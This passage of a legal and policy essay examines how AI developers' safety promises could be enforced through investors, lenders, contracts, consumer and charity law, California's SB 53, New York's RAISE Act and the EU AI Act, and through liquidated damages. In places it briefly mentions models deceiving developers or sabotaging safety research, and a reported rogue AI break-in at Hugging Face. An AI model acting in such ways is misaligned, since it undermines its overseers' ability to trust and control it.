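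Anthropic's statements about the past are the easiest to test, because it either held back its most capable model and lost revenue as a result or did not. Whether the eventual safeguards were "satisfactory" is a matter of opinion, and a stated opinion can mislead if the company did not really hold it or left out facts that undercut it. General aspirations are even weaker grounds for enforcement. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were never legally binding, according to ABC News.

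A promise is false only if the company never meant to keep it or was already breaking it. A lender or an insurer could avoid this limitation by requiring regular statements of fact. For example, the contract could require the developer to write in every quarterly report: "We released no Covered Model this quarter before the Tester published its report." After the release on 10 April, the developer would have to either admit the breach or publish a false statement in a report that its chief executive and finance chief must sign and certify.

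Risk warnings make investors' claims harder to win. An investor whom Anthropic told that its models might cause a catastrophe cannot easily claim that the risk was hidden, and courts read optimistic forecasts together with the cautions around them. But a company cannot safely describe something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse user data without mentioning that one already had. Anthropic disclosed its four break-in incidents before it filed, so it is fairly well protected against claims about them. It would have less protection if it had known about another incident and not disclosed it.

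However well the statement is drafted, two limits remain. Buyers can recover only if the share price falls, so the company owes them nothing for a breach that investors never notice or that they welcome. And because the company pays the damages, present shareholders largely compensate past ones, while the model's victims get nothing. SEC fines are smaller. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, half the gain in the example, over misleading statements about the safety of its 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people.

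### Investors who profit from an early release

The people who hold these powers usually make money when the developer does. If an early release earns $400 million and adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs the company $10 billion, its shareholders gain $300 million on average. They also cannot lose more than they invested, however much damage the model does to others.

Investors can use their influence against a board, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he was back within days after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. A later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety, so it was not a clean test of a safety decision. It did show that directors with an undoubted right to remove a chief executive could fail to make the removal last. Several of Anthropic's newest shareholders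 have a further reason to favour speed. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC all make chips or chip parts, and they sell more when AI grows faster.

The usual reply is that big pension and index funds own part of almost every company. Such a fund shares in the developer's profits, but it also bears part of any damage to banks, airlines and power companies. Suppose the other companies in its portfolio are worth $60 trillion in total, and an AI disaster would destroy 10% of that, or $6 trillion. A fund that owns the same percentage of every company would take the same share of this loss as of the $400 million gain, so it should oppose the early release if the release raises the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 15,000.

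Diversified owners also have less reason to race. If Anthropic waits and a customer moves to Google, a fund that owns both companies loses little. This partly addresses the collective action problem that developers keep citing, although most funds own little or none of OpenAI.

The argument holds only if the release would add little to the value of the rest of the portfolio. If it made those holdings just 0.001% more valuable, through better software or faster drug discovery, that would be worth $600 million, more than the developer's own gain. Whether the release is in the fund's interest would then depend on how likely a disaster is, and the fund's managers know less about that than the developer does. The fund's calculation also leaves out deaths among people who own no shares.

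Some evidence suggests that large funds act on this broader interest. Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal (2021), in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, found that the three largest index managers tended to press big emitters, and that companies in which they held larger stakes later emitted less. This is a correlation, and emissions are much easier to measure than the risk from a model. The evidence also comes from companies where the funds' votes counted. At Anthropic, the funds would have to rely on persuasion or the threat to sell.

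### Investors and lenders against the five tests

| Test | Anthropic's public shareholders | Lender with a covenant | Investor paying in instalments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect a breach | Rarely, beyond what the company discloses | Yes, if it receives the Tester's report | Yes, if it receives the Tester's report |
| Has the right to act | Can sue, but cannot win a vote against the founders | Yes, if the loan contains the promise | Yes, until the last payment |
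| Has reason to act | Only if the share price falls, or if they are widely diversified | Weak while it expects repayment | Weak if it profits from the release |
| Can impose a large enough cost | Yes, in a successful securities claim after a large fall | Only if the developer needs the loan | Only if the money is hard to replace |
| Cannot be removed | Mostly, since the company cannot choose who buys its shares | Fails if the developer can repay early | Partly, since the developer can find another investor |

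A lender can fix much of the weakness shown in the middle column when it writes the loan. It could bar early repayment for five years and replace its own discretion with a fixed fee that the developer owes as soon as the Decider finds a breach. On a $10 billion loan, a 5% fee would be $500 million, enough to outweigh the $400 million gain if detection were certain. The lender would then profit from enforcing the promise instead of losing a customer's goodwill and getting nothing in return. However, the developer would certainly ask a court whether a fee that size was a penalty.

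## Going to court, and who may sue

A court can hear a case against a developer only if someone with standing brings a claim. It dismisses claims from anyone else without deciding whether the developer broke its promise. In American federal courts, the person suing must show a concrete injury that the developer caused and that a ruling could put right. Suppose a biologist learns that the developer in the earlier example released its model on 10 April, four days before the Tester's report. If the early release alarmed her but did not harm her, a federal court would dismiss her claim.

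Who has standing depends on the kind of claim. (Shareholders' claims, covered in the previous section, have their own rules.)

| Route | Who may sue | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A party to the contract | Money for proven losses, sometimes an order |
| Third-party beneficiary claim | Someone the parties meant to benefit | The same as for a party |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on the promise and lost by it | Often the money spent in reliance |
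| Deceptive practices | Government agencies, and in many states customers | Orders, fines and refunds |
| Charity law | The state attorney general, occasionally a donor or director | Orders protecting the charity's assets, removal of directors |
| Frontier AI laws | State attorneys general, or the European Commission | Fines |

### Claims based on a promise

To win a claim for breach of contract, an enforcer must prove that there was a contract, that it met its own obligations, that the developer broke a term, and that the breach caused it a loss. Under the sample promise, the enforcer can prove the breach from dates, but the loss is much harder to show. If the Tester's report is favourable, a lender has lost nothing it can measure, and an American court might award it one dollar. The lender could instead ask for an order to withdraw the model. But judges grant such orders only when money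 would be an inadequate remedy, and once the report is out on 14 April, there is little left to order. The independent trustee also signs the sample contract, so it could sue if the lender preferred not to.

A published safety framework is usually not a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in exchange for it. A customer might argue that its purchase agreement includes the framework. The developer would probably reply that the written agreement is complete without it and caps damages anyway. A large customer can prevent this argument by attaching the framework to the agreement before signing.

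An outsider can sometimes enforce a contract between other people. California's Supreme Court set out the test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must show that it would in fact benefit from the contract, that the parties were motivated to give it that benefit, and that letting it sue fits the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. An ordinary member of the public would probably fail this test, because the benefit they get from safer AI is small and shared by everyone.

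Promises to a government are no easier for outsiders to enforce. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that certain clinics could not sue drug makers for overcharging them, even though the drug makers had agreed with the federal government to cap those clinics' prices. So even if the White House Accord were a contract, a citizen might not be able to enforce it.

Commercial contracts also tend to include a clause denying rights to third parties. A drafter who wants more enforcers can instead name a charity or research institute that may sue. The amendment lock should then protect that right too, or the developer and lender could agree to delete it.

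Promissory estoppel can help someone without a contract enforce a promise. The person suing must generally show that the company made a clear promise, that they reasonably relied on it in a way the company could foresee, and that they suffered a loss as a result. In 1982 two Minnesota newspapers promised a source anonymity and then named him, and he lost his job. The state's highest court found no enforceable contract but in 1992 upheld $200,000 in damages under promissory estoppel.

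A hospital group might bring a similar claim if it spent $2 million building a system on a model because the developer had publicly promised independent testing, then had to scrap the system when it learned the testing had not been done. The developer's best defence would be that it had reserved the right to change its framework, so nobody should have relied on it. Even if the group won, it might recover only its $2 million.

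### Deceptive practices

Consumer law can apply to a promise that misled people even if it was never part of a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. A developer could reply that nobody chooses a chatbot because of its biology testing, or that the framework only described an ambition. The first reply is fairly good against a claim about ordinary users, but weaker if the customers are banks or hospitals that ask suppliers about safety.

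Private citizens cannot sue under the federal law, and a first offence usually leads to an order, not a fine. Breaking the order is expensive. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the agency accused it of violating that order. That is many times the $400 million gain in the running example, but it came seven years after the order. An administration that praises self-policing also seems unlikely to act quickly.

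State attorneys general enforce similar laws and have been more willing to sue. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing the company of ignoring safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT knowing it was harmful, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, a court order and the surrender of profits. It is mostly about harm to users, particularly children, rather than a skipped test. But the case could help settle how far a developer's general assurances of safety can count as deceptive.

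California's general law on unfair competition lets the state seek up to $2,500 per violation, which adds up if a court counts each misleading message separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A developer that repeated a false safety claim to every business customer could face a separate penalty for each one. A private person can sue under the same law only after losing money or property, and can win a court order or a refund but not damages.

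A recent New York law lets the state's attorney general challenge "unfair" and "abusive" practices as well as deceptive ones, and removes a requirement that the conduct be "consumer-oriented" (Arnold & Porter, *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act, Expanding State Enforcement Power*, 2026). Removing that requirement could matter for promises that a developer makes mainly to other businesses. Private individuals can still sue only over deception (Inside Class Actions, *New York Passes the FAIR Business Practices Act*, 2025).

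### Charity law and the OpenAI restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, so unlike most companies it has a charitable promise that can be enforced. The law generally makes the state attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets, because the public a charity serves is too large and vague a group to sue for itself. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so both states' attorneys general had a say when the company wanted to restructure its business in 2025.

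They agreed not to oppose the plan on 28 October 2025, after OpenAI accepted conditions. One was the power, mentioned in the previous section, of the foundation's safety committee to halt a release. Delaware's statement of the terms includes several others:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
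- The safety committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- At least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must stay off the company's board, though OpenAI had a year to arrange this.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

OpenAI's directors are supposed to leave profit out of safety decisions altogether, which is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance profit against other interests. An attorney general who suspected that they had weighed profit in such a decision could demand records, sue to protect the charity's interests, and in a serious case ask a court to remove directors. California can also try to enforce its written agreement with OpenAI.

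But the terms mostly give the committee powers without obliging it to use them. If the committee looked at the evidence and let a dangerous model go on sale, the attorney general would struggle to identify a broken term. Proving that directors thought about revenue would be almost as hard unless somebody had written it down. The sample promise is much less ambitious, but a breach of it would be far easier to prove.

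The attorneys general also got these terms when OpenAI most needed their cooperation. They can still investigate and sue, but they can no longer hold up the restructuring. Neither attorney general has comparable power over Anthropic, Google or Meta, which are not controlled by charities.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's founding promise. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. His main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The potential remedy was far larger than any other in this section. Ruwitch (2026) reported that if Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to hand up to $150 billion to OpenAI's own foundation. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

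Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. The nine jurors deliberated for two hours. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had sued in 2024, four years after his last contribution. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jurors had to decide first whether he had sued in time, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for their finding and suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the finding was about facts, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports.

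The case does not rule out donors enforcing a founding promise. Musk's claims reached a jury, which is further than most people who worry about OpenAI's mission could hope to get. But the case shows that a donor's claim is poorly suited to a promise that erodes gradually. OpenAI changed over several years, and a donor who sues at the first sign of trouble may have too little evidence, while waiting for conclusive proof may mean missing the deadline. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring most actions to enforce a charitable trust, so the state can watch a slow change for longer before deciding whether to sue.

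Musk's motives were also mixed, because he owned a competing AI company. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic for slowing a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. A rival may still be right about a breach, and few other people could have paid for such a case. But a rival would benefit greatly from a court order to dismantle its competitor, whether or not the order made anyone safer.

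### Breaking one's own framework in California

Unlike the older routes, SB 53 makes a company's failure to follow its own published framework unlawful in itself. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessors and the internal use of models. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* has the full text.

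The attorney general would have to prove that the developer is covered, that its framework required something, and that the developer did not do it, but not that anyone was hurt. The law makes an exception for false statements about compliance that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for the failure to comply. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

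A $1 million fine is 0.25% of the $400 million gain in the running example. The section does not define how to count violations. Even if a court counted each day as a separate violation, as the FRONTIER Act would, a 40-day breach would cost the developer only $40 million. A finding that the developer broke the law might hurt it more than the fine, because loan agreements commonly require the borrower to obey the law in all important respects. A lender with such a clause could perhaps treat a serious breach of the framework as a breach of the loan agreement.

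The developer can also change its framework without anyone else's consent. It must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't have to be a good one. Read literally, the 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so it might weaken a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new rule four weeks later. The attorney general could answer that the developer must comply with the framework published at the time. That seems the better reading, but the wording is open to dispute.

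The law also gives a developer a reason to write a vague framework, because one that states only that the company "considers" outside testing is nearly impossible to break. New York's version calls for developers to describe their practices "in detail", which should help a little.

Employees who face retaliation for reporting risks can sue, but only for a court order and their lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A customer who lost money might also try to sue under the general unfair competition law, which covers many business practices that other statutes forbid. A developer would object that the legislature meant for only the attorney general to enforce SB 53. That objection may succeed, although SB 53's limit on who may sue applies only to the civil penalty.

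### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was its first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required any model with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply.

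OpenAI said the framework didn't require the safeguards, and did not claim to have them in place. It said they were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear.

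So the dispute is about what the promise meant, which a well-drafted trigger would have made clear. OpenAI also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. On OpenAI's reading, the company both interprets the rule and does the measuring that determines whether it applies. A court would not have to defer to OpenAI on either point, but it would need expert witnesses and a lot of time.

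It is unclear what happened to the complaint. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a suit or penalty over the model since. Investigations can take years, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way. For now, other developers have no ruling that shows how strictly California will interpret their frameworks.

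### Whether attorneys general will find out, and act

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint fits this description, because it arose from a watchdog's comparison of two public documents. If a breach left no public trace, an insider would have to report it. Ziosi says the law trusts companies to design their own precautions and lets government check them, and concludes that California still has to strengthen those checks.

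The law's reporting duties may not cover some dramatic events. They apply to critical safety incidents, which generally involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the law, and that state senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers the gap a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the incident.

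The officials seem keen to act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in a September interview that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Hugging Face incident, and called the matter "a top priority" (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His office had announced plans the previous autumn to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI about the break-in (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). But an elected official gains much more from confronting an unpopular company after a frightening incident than from suing over a test that finished four days late and hurt nobody.

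### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of what they have promised.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
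|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties available from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office for reports | European Commission |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Breaking one's own framework | A violation | A violation | Not by itself, but evidence of failing to manage risk |
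| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |

New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes under the RAISE Act "modest" and reports that the governor pushed hard for lower penalties. The bill the legislature first passed would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act bars private suits over violations (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). But the New York State Senate's *A. 9449* shows that it leaves other legal claims intact, so a customer could still sue for breach of contract or deception. It also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

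On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the law and was still hiring for it, and large developers have until 1 January to register with the state, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers also have to pay the costs of the office that oversees them, but unlike an auditor's clients, they gain no say over it by paying.

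Illinois has gone further in detecting violations. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, and carries the same penalties. From 2028, it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the framework requirements, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains. The developer must send a redacted copy of the audit report to the attorney general within 30 days of receiving it. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an outsider's findings to be sent to the official who can sue. KPMG warns that the federal government may try to override all three.

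The EU's fines can be much larger. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate the model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

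Private citizens cannot impose these fines either, although businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission. The EU law is a poor fit for the sample promise, because a developer that waited only 26 days for its Tester might still have managed the risk well by other means. If the developer had skipped biological testing altogether, the Commission would have a much stronger case and could impose a fine large enough to matter.

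### How long a case takes

Musk filed his federal case in August 2024 and lost about 21 months later, in May 2026. Between August 2025 and early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, about one every two months. At that rate, a company would release around ten models during a case as long as Musk's. By the time a court ruled that the developer should have waited before releasing the first one, few customers would still be using it.

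A court can act sooner by granting a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial. The person asking must generally show that they will probably win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order is fair to both sides and in the public interest. Musk asked for one in late November 2024 to stop OpenAI's conversion, and the judge refused in early March 2025. Judges move faster in an emergency. A judge ruled ten days after Parler sued Amazon, and a court can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two.

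Federal rules generally require whoever obtains such a fast order to put up security, to cover the developer's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Judges have some freedom to set a low figure, but if a delay might cost the developer $400 million, a charity or a small insurer would be taking a serious risk. Judges will also be reluctant to take a Covered Model off the market when they have only two days to learn what one is.

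Arbitration, in which the parties agree to obey a private decider, would mainly change the timetable. In the sample promise, the Decider is an arbitrator and has only 14 days to rule. Parties who don't want to design their own procedure can adopt existing rules, such as the International Chamber of Commerce's, under which an emergency arbitrator should normally rule within 15 days of receiving the file. A court can then confirm and enforce the award. It can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator who exceeded their powers, so an arbitrator's mistake about the biology would usually stand.

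Arbitration has drawbacks for everyone outside the contract. Hearings are normally private, and a ruling sets no precedent for the next developer, so the contract should require the Decider to publish at least the finding. Arbitration also gives no one else the right to bring a claim, because only the parties agreed to it. Public officials can still sue. The US Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a worker's agreement to arbitrate did not stop a federal agency from taking the employer to court. Likewise, a developer could not use an arbitration clause to stop California's attorney general from suing.

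### Courts against the five tests

How well a court enforces a commitment depends on who brings the case, so the table scores the three parties best placed to sue.

| Test | Party to a contract | State attorney general | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect a breach | Yes, if the contract requires evidence | Partly, through company reports, staff and the press | Usually, since it can demand records and test the model |
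| Has the right to act | Yes | Yes, under SB 53 now and the RAISE Act from January | Yes, if the company also failed to manage the risk |
| Has reason to act | Varies, as the earlier sections describe | Strong after a public scandal, weak after a quiet breach | Uncertain, since its power to fine is only months old |
| Can impose a large enough cost | Rarely, because the loss is hard to prove | Not under the AI laws, but perhaps for deception | Yes |
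| Cannot be removed | Yes, while the contract cannot be changed without consent | Mostly, though the company can rewrite its framework | Yes, unless the company leaves the EU market |

The party to the contract is in a fairly strong position to sue. Its one serious weakness is that it has to prove how much money it lost from a four-day breach, and a court might award it only a dollar if it can't. It can avoid having to prove the loss by agreeing on a sum in the contract.

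## Setting damages in advance

When a company breaks a contract, an American court tries to put the other side in the position it would have been in if the company had kept the contract. Open Casebook's *Remedies* gives the standard wording, from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law. This works well for a buyer whose steel never arrives, who can show what replacement steel cost. A lender or insurer that holds a safety promise usually has no similar cost to show. It also cannot claim for the risk to people whom a dangerous model might harm, because they have not signed the contract.

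Economists call a breach efficient if the company that breaks the contract could compensate the other side in full and still come out ahead. The law article *A theory of efficient penalty* explains that this idea supports an argument against enforcing penalties, since they might deter a breach that leaves everyone better off. The argument works only when damages cover everyone's losses. Suppose a developer breaks its contract with a lender by releasing a model early, and earns $320 million while the lender loses nothing. The breach is efficient for the two of them, but if the early release adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs the public $1 trillion, it also imposes an expected loss of $1 billion on people outside the contract.

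The parties can avoid proving a loss by agreeing on liquidated damages, a sum fixed in the contract that the developer owes if it breaches. The sum has to be large enough to deter a breach and small enough for a court to enforce.

### How large the sum has to be

The condition for deterrence in the first section needs only small changes to fit an agreed sum, *S*. As before, *G* is the developer's gain and *p* the chance of detection. Let *r* be the chance that the Decider then rules against the developer, and *k* the chance that the enforcer collects the money. The sum deters a developer that cares only about money if

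*S* × *p* × *r* × *k* > *G*.

This leaves out the chance that the enforcer knows of a breach and does nothing, because an enforcer that stands to receive hundreds of millions of dollars will usually claim the money.

The figures in this example are invented. Access problems extend the Tester's work under the sample promise to eight weeks, and the developer releases the model at the start of that period instead of waiting. The model earns $40 million a week, so the developer gains $320 million. If the chance of detection is 0.8, the chance of a breach ruling is 0.7 and the chance of collection is 0.9, the chance that the developer pays is 0.504. To deter early release, the damages must therefore exceed $320 million ÷ 0.504, or about $635 million.

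This model earns SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million in a little over four hours.

The parties can reduce the sum they need by making payment more likely.

| Change to the contract | Detection | Ruling | Collection | Sum needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | $635 million |
| Clear dates, and missing records count as a breach | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | $468 million |
| The same, plus regular checks by the Tester | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | $394 million |
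| The same, plus money set aside beforehand | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | $355 million |

A flat sum fits some breaches badly. At these rates, the developer that released its model four days early, on 10 April, would have gained about $23 million but owed $635 million, nearly 28 times as much. A daily rate follows the gain more closely. With the original chances, the rate would have to be about $11.3 million a day, so a developer would owe $45 million for four days and the full $635 million for eight weeks.

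### The penalty rule in America

The penalty rule limits the damages that parties can agree on in advance. Section 356 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts* allows a sum that is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. It makes an unreasonably large sum unenforceable. Under the same section, a penalty in a bond is unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss.

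Under Section 356, courts compare the agreed sum with the enforcer's loss, whereas deterrence depends on the developer's gain. The insurer in the earlier example expected an extra $10 million a year in claims if the developer skipped the test, and $635 million is more than 60 times that. Because losses from AI are hard to prove, the parties have some latitude, but probably not that much. Nearly half of the $635 million is also included only because the developer might escape paying, and a judge could easily see that part as punishment.

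An enforcer with more to lose can justify a larger sum. In the pool described in the section on insurers, for example, five developers would each owe $4 billion after a disaster. If one developer's early release adds a 1% chance of such a disaster, the other four together face an expected loss of $160 million. They could reasonably ask for that much in compensation, enough to deter a release about two weeks early. California law also helps enforcers a little, because a developer that challenges the sum in a business contract has to show that it was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it.

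The 5% fee proposed earlier for a $10 billion loan would be hard to defend under section 356. The fee comes to $500 million, and a lender that still expects full repayment has little loss to justify it.

### The penalty rule in England

English law gives an enforcer more freedom to set the sum. In the leading case, *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court declined to abolish the rule against penalties but held that the sum does not have to be an estimate of loss. It is unenforceable only if the burden on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the other side has in performance. The sum may be meant to deter a breach, but not simply to punish one.

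The older cases the court discussed show what else can count as a legitimate interest. In 1904 judges upheld a charge of £500 a week for delivering ships late, and in 1915 they upheld a charge of £5 for every tyre a garage sold below the manufacturer's list price. The manufacturer lost nothing directly on these sales, but it had an interest in stopping price-cutting from spreading. An enforcer that held safety promises from several developers could similarly argue that leaving one breach unpunished would encourage the other developers to break theirs.

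The court decided a second appeal at the same time, about an £85 charge for staying too long in a free car park at a retail park. According to Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*, the charge was lawful because it kept spaces free for shoppers and paid for running the scheme. The ruling is encouraging for safety promises because the company that collected the charge was partly protecting other people's interests. But £85 is a small sum, and a judge may still be reluctant to enforce a charge of hundreds of millions for releasing a model too early.

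The developer would also have to overcome a strong presumption that well-advised parties with similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate. The contract should therefore record that both sides had lawyers, what the enforcer is trying to protect, and how the parties arrived at the figure.

If the sum is a penalty, an English court cancels it and leaves the enforcer with ordinary damages, which may be close to nothing, so asking for too much is risky. If the clause has a 50% chance of being enforced, the $635 million has to double to $1.27 billion to deter the breach, and a clause that large is even less likely to be enforced. A smaller sum that a court will almost certainly enforce may deter more. Some other legal systems let judges reduce an excessive sum instead of cancelling it, as the Council of Europe recommended in 1978.

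### Drafting around the rule

In England the penalty rule applies only to payments for breach. The UK Supreme Court explained that if a contract makes a sum due when somebody does not do a thing, but never obliges them to do it, the sum cannot be a penalty. The parties could therefore replace the ban in the sample promise with a price:

> The Developer may release a Covered Model before the Tester's report if it pays the Enforcer $11.3 million for each day until the report is published.

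Judges look at a term's substance, not its label, so the developer must really be free to pay and release the model. In exchange for this legal safety, the enforcer gives up its other remedies. Because an early release would no longer be a breach, a court would have no reason to order the developer to withdraw the model, and the release would not put the developer in default on its other loans.

A contract can also avoid the rule by making a breach change the price of something else, as in *Makdessi*. Two businessmen sold 47.4% of the shares in their advertising group to a subsidiary of WPP for up to $147.5 million, payable in stages. One of them, Makdessi, later broke a promise not to compete. Under the contract, he then lost his remaining payments, and the buyer could take the rest of his shares at a reduced price. The court upheld both terms. According to Blackstone Chambers' summary,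 it treated the first as a price adjustment and the second as an option to buy.

An investor could likewise agree to pay less for its shares if the Tester's certificate is missing. A lender could charge a lower interest rate for as long as the certificates keep arriving. On a $10 billion loan, though, losing the discount for a year would cost the developer $635 million only if the discount were more than six percentage points, and few loans charge enough interest to allow one that large.

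These techniques do not work everywhere. In 2012, in a case about bank charges for overdrawn accounts, Australia's highest court extended the penalty rule to some payments that do not depend on a breach. The UK court refused to follow that decision, partly because such payments are common in ordinary contracts, for example as fees for repaying a loan early. American courts will enforce a term that gives a party a real choice between performing and paying, but they check whether the term is a disguised penalty. The parties should therefore choose the governing law before setting the sum.

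### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause shows what can happen to a large promise when nobody can estimate the damages from breaking it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a way for AI developers to share extreme profits. A developer might promise to give away 10% of its profits above a threshold such as 1% of world economic output, or more than $1 trillion a year at present.

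The main worry in English law is a breach before the profits arrive. A developer that expects a windfall could sell the relevant technology to a company that never signed the clause, and the developer's shareholders could take shares in the buyer as payment. The charity or other body that received the promise would then have to sue over profits that nobody has earned yet. English courts can put a value on a lost chance, but they ignore chances that amount to "remote speculation". A judge might well view profits of $1 trillion a year that way until shortly before a company earned them. The developer would hold most of the evidence to the contrary.

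The charity could instead ask for specific performance, a court order to carry out the promise. But courts generally refuse one when money would be an adequate remedy, when the promise was a pure gift, or when obeying would break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

Breaching the clause is then cheap for the developer. Suppose it expects to owe $100 billion under the clause and thinks it has only a 30% chance of losing in court if it sells the technology. Selling saves it $70 billion on average, minus legal fees and any damage to its reputation.

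There are partial replies to most of this:

- The parties could name experts in advance to value the lost chance. But a developer would press for sceptics, and it will always know more than they do about how close the windfall is.
- They could agree in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, which might stop the developer from arguing otherwise. A court might treat that as a penalty, since it could lead to enormous damages for the loss of money that may never have come.
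- The developer could promise a special class of shares instead of cash. Courts are more willing to order the transfer of something that the other side can't buy elsewhere.
- The charity could give something in return, so that the promise is no longer a gift.
- A court can disregard a transfer to a sham company, and can sometimes undo a sale at far below its value if the seller meant to cheat its creditors.

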